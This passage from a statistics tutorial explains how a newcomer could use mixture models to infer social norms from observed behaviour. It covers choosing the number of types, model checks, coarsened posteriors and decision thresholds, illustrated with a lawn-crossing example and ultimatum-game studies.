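*Extending mixtures of factor models using the restricted multivariate skew-normal distribution* (2013) notes that there is no clear consensus on which criterion is best. For a norm learner, the choice should depend on the task. BIC suits a newcomer who wants to know whether a norm explains the crowd's behaviour, while ICL suits one who needs to pick out individuals to imitate. But BIC often chooses too many types on real data, sometimes the largest number considered. Celeux and colleagues attribute this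 to its penalty, which depends on the data only through the sample size. All these criteria only rank the candidate models against each other, so the top-ranked model may still be a bad one.

### Two types or three?

The criteria gave conflicting results in a study of the ultimatum game. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, reanalysed an experiment at Tilburg University in which 136 people, mostly students, made choices for both roles in six prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six small ultimatum games. In each ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, chose between an equal split of 100 points and an unequal one, ranging from 60–40 to 85–15. The other player, the responder, could reject the unequal split, which left both with 10 points.

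The researchers kept the 96 people whose individually estimated preferences fell within set limits. They then used EM to fit one, two and three types, each with its own dislike of being behind, dislike of being ahead, moral concern and level of noise. Moral concern again means caring about what would happen if the other person acted the same way. The estimates were:

| Model | Share | Dislike of being behind | Dislike of being ahead | Moral concern |
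|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 61% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| | 39% | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.19 |
| Three types | 29% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| | 33% | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.22 |
| | 38% | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.19 |

A negative value for dislike of being ahead means that people enjoy it, so both models contain a group of nearly 40% who enjoy being ahead. The models differ in how they classify everyone else. The three-type model divides them into people who dislike inequality in either direction and people who have moral concern but no clear feelings about who is ahead.

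| Measure | One type | Two types | Three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −2,063.3 | −1,902.8 | −1,865.9 |
| Entropy | 0 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| ICL | 4,144.8 | 3,850.6 | 3,809.2 |
| NEC | undefined | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Three types give the best ICL, but two give the best NEC. The third type improves the log-likelihood by 37, which easily outweighs ICL's penalties for five extra parameters and added ambiguity. The published ICL values add the entropy once instead of twice, but three types are best either way. NEC is worse with three types because the third adds only 23% to the improvement over one type while more than tripling the entropy. That entropy is still only 13% of what it would be if each person were equally likely to belong to any type, so three types looks like a reasonable choice. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe focus on three, partly because the original study did.

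The disagreement over the number of types matters only if it changes what the learner does. A newcomer who reaches the same norm with two types as with three doesn't need to know which number is right. The exclusion of 40 participants is a bigger worry, because some of them may have been careless or belonged to a type missing from the model.

### Checks that don't take the model for granted

A better test is to fit the types to some of the people and then calculate how probable the other people's behaviour is under those types. This exposes types that fit only the quirks of particular individuals. It may not expose types that artificially divide a continuum, since two types were enough to predict three walks perfectly in the earlier crowd, whose crossing rates were evenly spread.

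Holding out people at random also fails to detect copying. When everybody copied the first walker of the day, a model fitted to half of Monday's walkers would have predicted the other half very well and failed on Tuesday. The newcomer should therefore hold out whole days, or any other group whose members could have influenced each other.

New situations are a harder test. In the evenly spread crowd, watching people for ten walks instead of three reveals the problem. The two-type model predicts that 3% of people will cross exactly five times, but 9% do. The open lawn described earlier is another such test, and it can separate a norm from a taste for the path. But new situations don't reveal errors that carry over to them, such as a shared dislike of grass on two lawns where people believe the same norm applies.

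A failure in a new situation can also be hard to interpret. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe used their estimates of each person's preferences to predict behaviour in a standard ultimatum game. They predicted that people would, on average, reject offers below about 3% of the money, but the average threshold in an earlier experiment was 33%. The model may be wrong, but the games also differed. The Tilburg participants didn't know which role they would have, which tends to make people more generous, and 81% of them accepted even the 85–15 split. The researchers treat their predictions as qualitative for such reasons.

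Posterior predictive simulation checks whether the fitted model could have produced the data. The learner draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a crowd of the same size, computes a summary of its behaviour, and repeats this many times. If the real crowd's summary is extreme compared with the simulated ones, the model fails to capture some feature of the real crowd's behaviour.

The choice of summary can determine whether a missing type is caught. In the example of the twenty walkers, four or more people cross exactly five times in only about 2 out of 1,000 crowds simulated from the best two-type fit, so the missing careless type shows up with this summary. But four or more people cross between four and six times in 18% of the simulated crowds, so a slightly broader summary would miss it. Choosing a summary because it looked odd in the data exaggerates the problem, so the newcomer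 should choose it beforehand. No set of summaries can reveal a wrong explanation that predicts the same behaviour as the right one.

Refitting from many starting points can reveal that EM got stuck, or that two very different answers fit equally well, as happened with the ten walkers. This tests the search rather than the model, so the model may still be wrong even if all the starts agree.

In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025) studied 85 people who took turns, in groups of five, to cooperate or defect. Besides using restarts, they first simulated 50 participants with known types and confirmed that their method could recover those types. This test shows whether the experiment provides enough data if the assumed types are right, but it would succeed even if real people were nothing like those types.

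### A type for everyone else

One repair is to add a background type that spreads its probability widely, so it can account for people who fit no other type. In the lawn example, it could treat every crossing rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Suppose the newcomer gives the background type a 10% share and divides the rest equally between compliant and selfish types with the usual rates. The background type's responsibility is then 87% for someone who crosses five times in ten walks and 5% for someone who crosses once. After one M-step on the crowd of ten, the compliant crossing rate is 0.11, close to the true 0.10. Without a background type, one of the two best solutions put that rate at 0.23.

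Anwar and colleagues instead allow for noise in single choices by including a "tremble", a small chance that a person's choice doesn't follow from their type, which they estimate at about 0.2. This accounts for occasional slips, but not for a person whose choices consistently fit none of the types. They classify 48% of people as free-riders, 28% as strategic cooperators, 10% as having social preferences and the remaining 14.5% as "altruists". They say this last group may include people they couldn't clearly classify, so a separate background type would help.

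One drawback of a background type is that the learner discards most of the evidence from anyone assigned to it, because that type behaves the same way with or without the norm. The type can also hide a group with its own rule, such as the college fellows. If the background type includes a large share of people, the newcomer should look at what they have in common before treating them as noise.

### Letting the number of types grow

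Dirichlet process mixtures can get the number of types wrong even when the types have the assumed shape. Miller and Harrison (2013) prove in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* that unlimited data doesn't fix this. Their proof covers the binomial distribution, which describes the number of crossings in a fixed number of walks.

The cause is the prior on group sizes. Given the number of groups, the probability of the sizes a₁, a₂, … is proportional to

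1 ÷ (a₁ × a₂ × …)

This strongly favours uneven groups. If the process divides 100 people into two groups, there is a 20% chance that one group contains a single person, compared with 0.4% for a 50–50 split. The model therefore penalises splitting one person off from a large group only lightly, and there are many people it could split off. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) works through the simplest case, in which all the data come from one bell curve. Even then, the probability that there is only one group goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

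The extra groups are usually tiny, so they do little harm to predictions. Many researchers ignore them, although a newcomer who does so could discard a rare but real type. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) describes more principled repairs, including merging similar groups and removing small ones, and placing a prior on the parameter that controls how readily new groups appear.

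A finite mixture with a prior on the number of types avoids this problem, but it still overcounts types when the assumed shape is slightly wrong, as Cai and colleagues found.

### Trusting the data less

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, accept that the model is slightly wrong and stop the learner from becoming too sure of it. An ordinary posterior assumes that the model produced exactly the observed data. Their coarsened posterior assumes only that the model produced data close to what the learner observed, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the measure of closeness. A good approximation is to raise the likelihood to a power ζ between 0 and 1:

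posterior ∝ prior × ∏ᵢ [Σₖ πₖ fₖ(i)]^ζ, where ζ = 1 ÷ (1 + n/m)

The learner chooses m, the largest number of observations the data may count for. When n is much smaller than m, ζ is close to 1 and has little effect. When n is much larger than m, the data carry about as much weight as m observations.

Miller and Dunson tested this on data from two groups with lopsided distributions, using a model of symmetric bell curves. The ordinary posterior kept adding groups as the sample grew to 10,000, while the coarsened posterior, with m set to 100, still favoured two. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) applies the method to blood cell measurements, where samples are so large that tiny errors in the assumed shapes would otherwise matter.

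On the lawn that people avoid only when it is wet, data from fifty walkers gave odds of nearly 5,000 to 1 in favour of a norm that does not exist. With m = 10 and the same fixed crossing rates, ζ is 1/6 and the odds fall to about 4 to 1. A hundred walkers would give 4.7 to 1 instead of 24 million to 1, and no number of walkers could push the odds above 5.5 to 1. The wrong answer is still the more probable one, but it is no longer nearly certain.

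This also weakens the evidence for real norms. The six walkers who favoured a norm by 84,000 to 1 would now favour it by about 1,200 to 1, which is still strong evidence. The loss matters more if a real norm has only a subtle effect, so that each person typically multiplies its odds by 1.1. A thousand people would ordinarily make the newcomer practically certain of the norm, but with m = 10 the odds could never rise above about 2.6 to 1.

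Choosing m therefore requires a judgement about how wrong the model might be. For testing whether a coin is fair, Miller and Dunson suggest setting m to 1/(2ε²), where ε is roughly the error to tolerate in the probability of heads. A tolerance of 0.02 gives an m of 1,250. With that setting, data from a coin that lands heads 51% of the time don't overturn the hypothesis that it is fair, but enough data from a 56% coin do. Miller and Dunson had no way to estimate m from the data.

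### What should the newcomer do?

Even a well-checked model may leave the newcomer unsure whether the norm exists, and they still have to cross the lawn or walk round it. Suppose the path takes an extra minute, and breaking a real norm is as bad for the newcomer as losing ten minutes. If the norm has probability p, then

- expected cost of taking the path: 1
- expected cost of crossing: 10p

The newcomer should keep off the grass whenever p is above 0.1. In general, the threshold is the loss from obeying divided by the loss from breaking a real norm.

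Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents either applied a threshold to p or followed norms sampled from the posterior. Suppose p is 0.3. A newcomer with the right threshold takes the path, for a loss of 1. One who samples takes the path 30% of the time and crosses 70% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4. One who waits until p reaches 0.95, the level used in the simulated village, crosses, for an expected loss of 3. A threshold of 0.95 would be right only if breaking a real norm were barely worse than taking the path.

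The calculation also depends on a reliable p. With five real norms in the village, only 32% of the candidate norms that the learner gave a probability of at least 0.95 were real. This doesn't change the decision in the lawn example, because 0.32 is still well above the threshold of 0.1. But if breaking a real norm meant losing only two minutes, the threshold would be 0.5. A newcomer who trusted the 95% would then keep off the grass, while one who corrected it to 32% would cross.

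Sampling has the advantage of testing doubtful norms. A newcomer who puts p at 0.2 and always obeys may take the long way round for years because of a norm that doesn't exist. If every violation of a real norm drew a reprimand, a single crossing would show whether the norm existed. The expected loss on that walk would be 2 minutes instead of 1, but there would be an 80% chance of saving a minute on every later walk, so the test would be worthwhile if the newcomer expected to make at least two more walks. If only a fifth of violations drew a reprimand, p would fall below 0.1 only after four crossings without a reprimand, and the risk would be much higher.

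Sampling doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake. At p = 0.2, it would have the newcomer cross on 80% of walks, whether a violation meant a frown or a ruined flower bed. It also works better for prohibitions than for long duties, which the village agents often abandoned halfway through. A more careful newcomer would obey by default and test a norm only when a mistake would do little harm and the result would be informative. Asking a passer-by who knows the rule is often better still. At p = 0.2, asking is worth up to 48 seconds even for a single walk, because there is an 80% chance that the answer will save the newcomer a minute.
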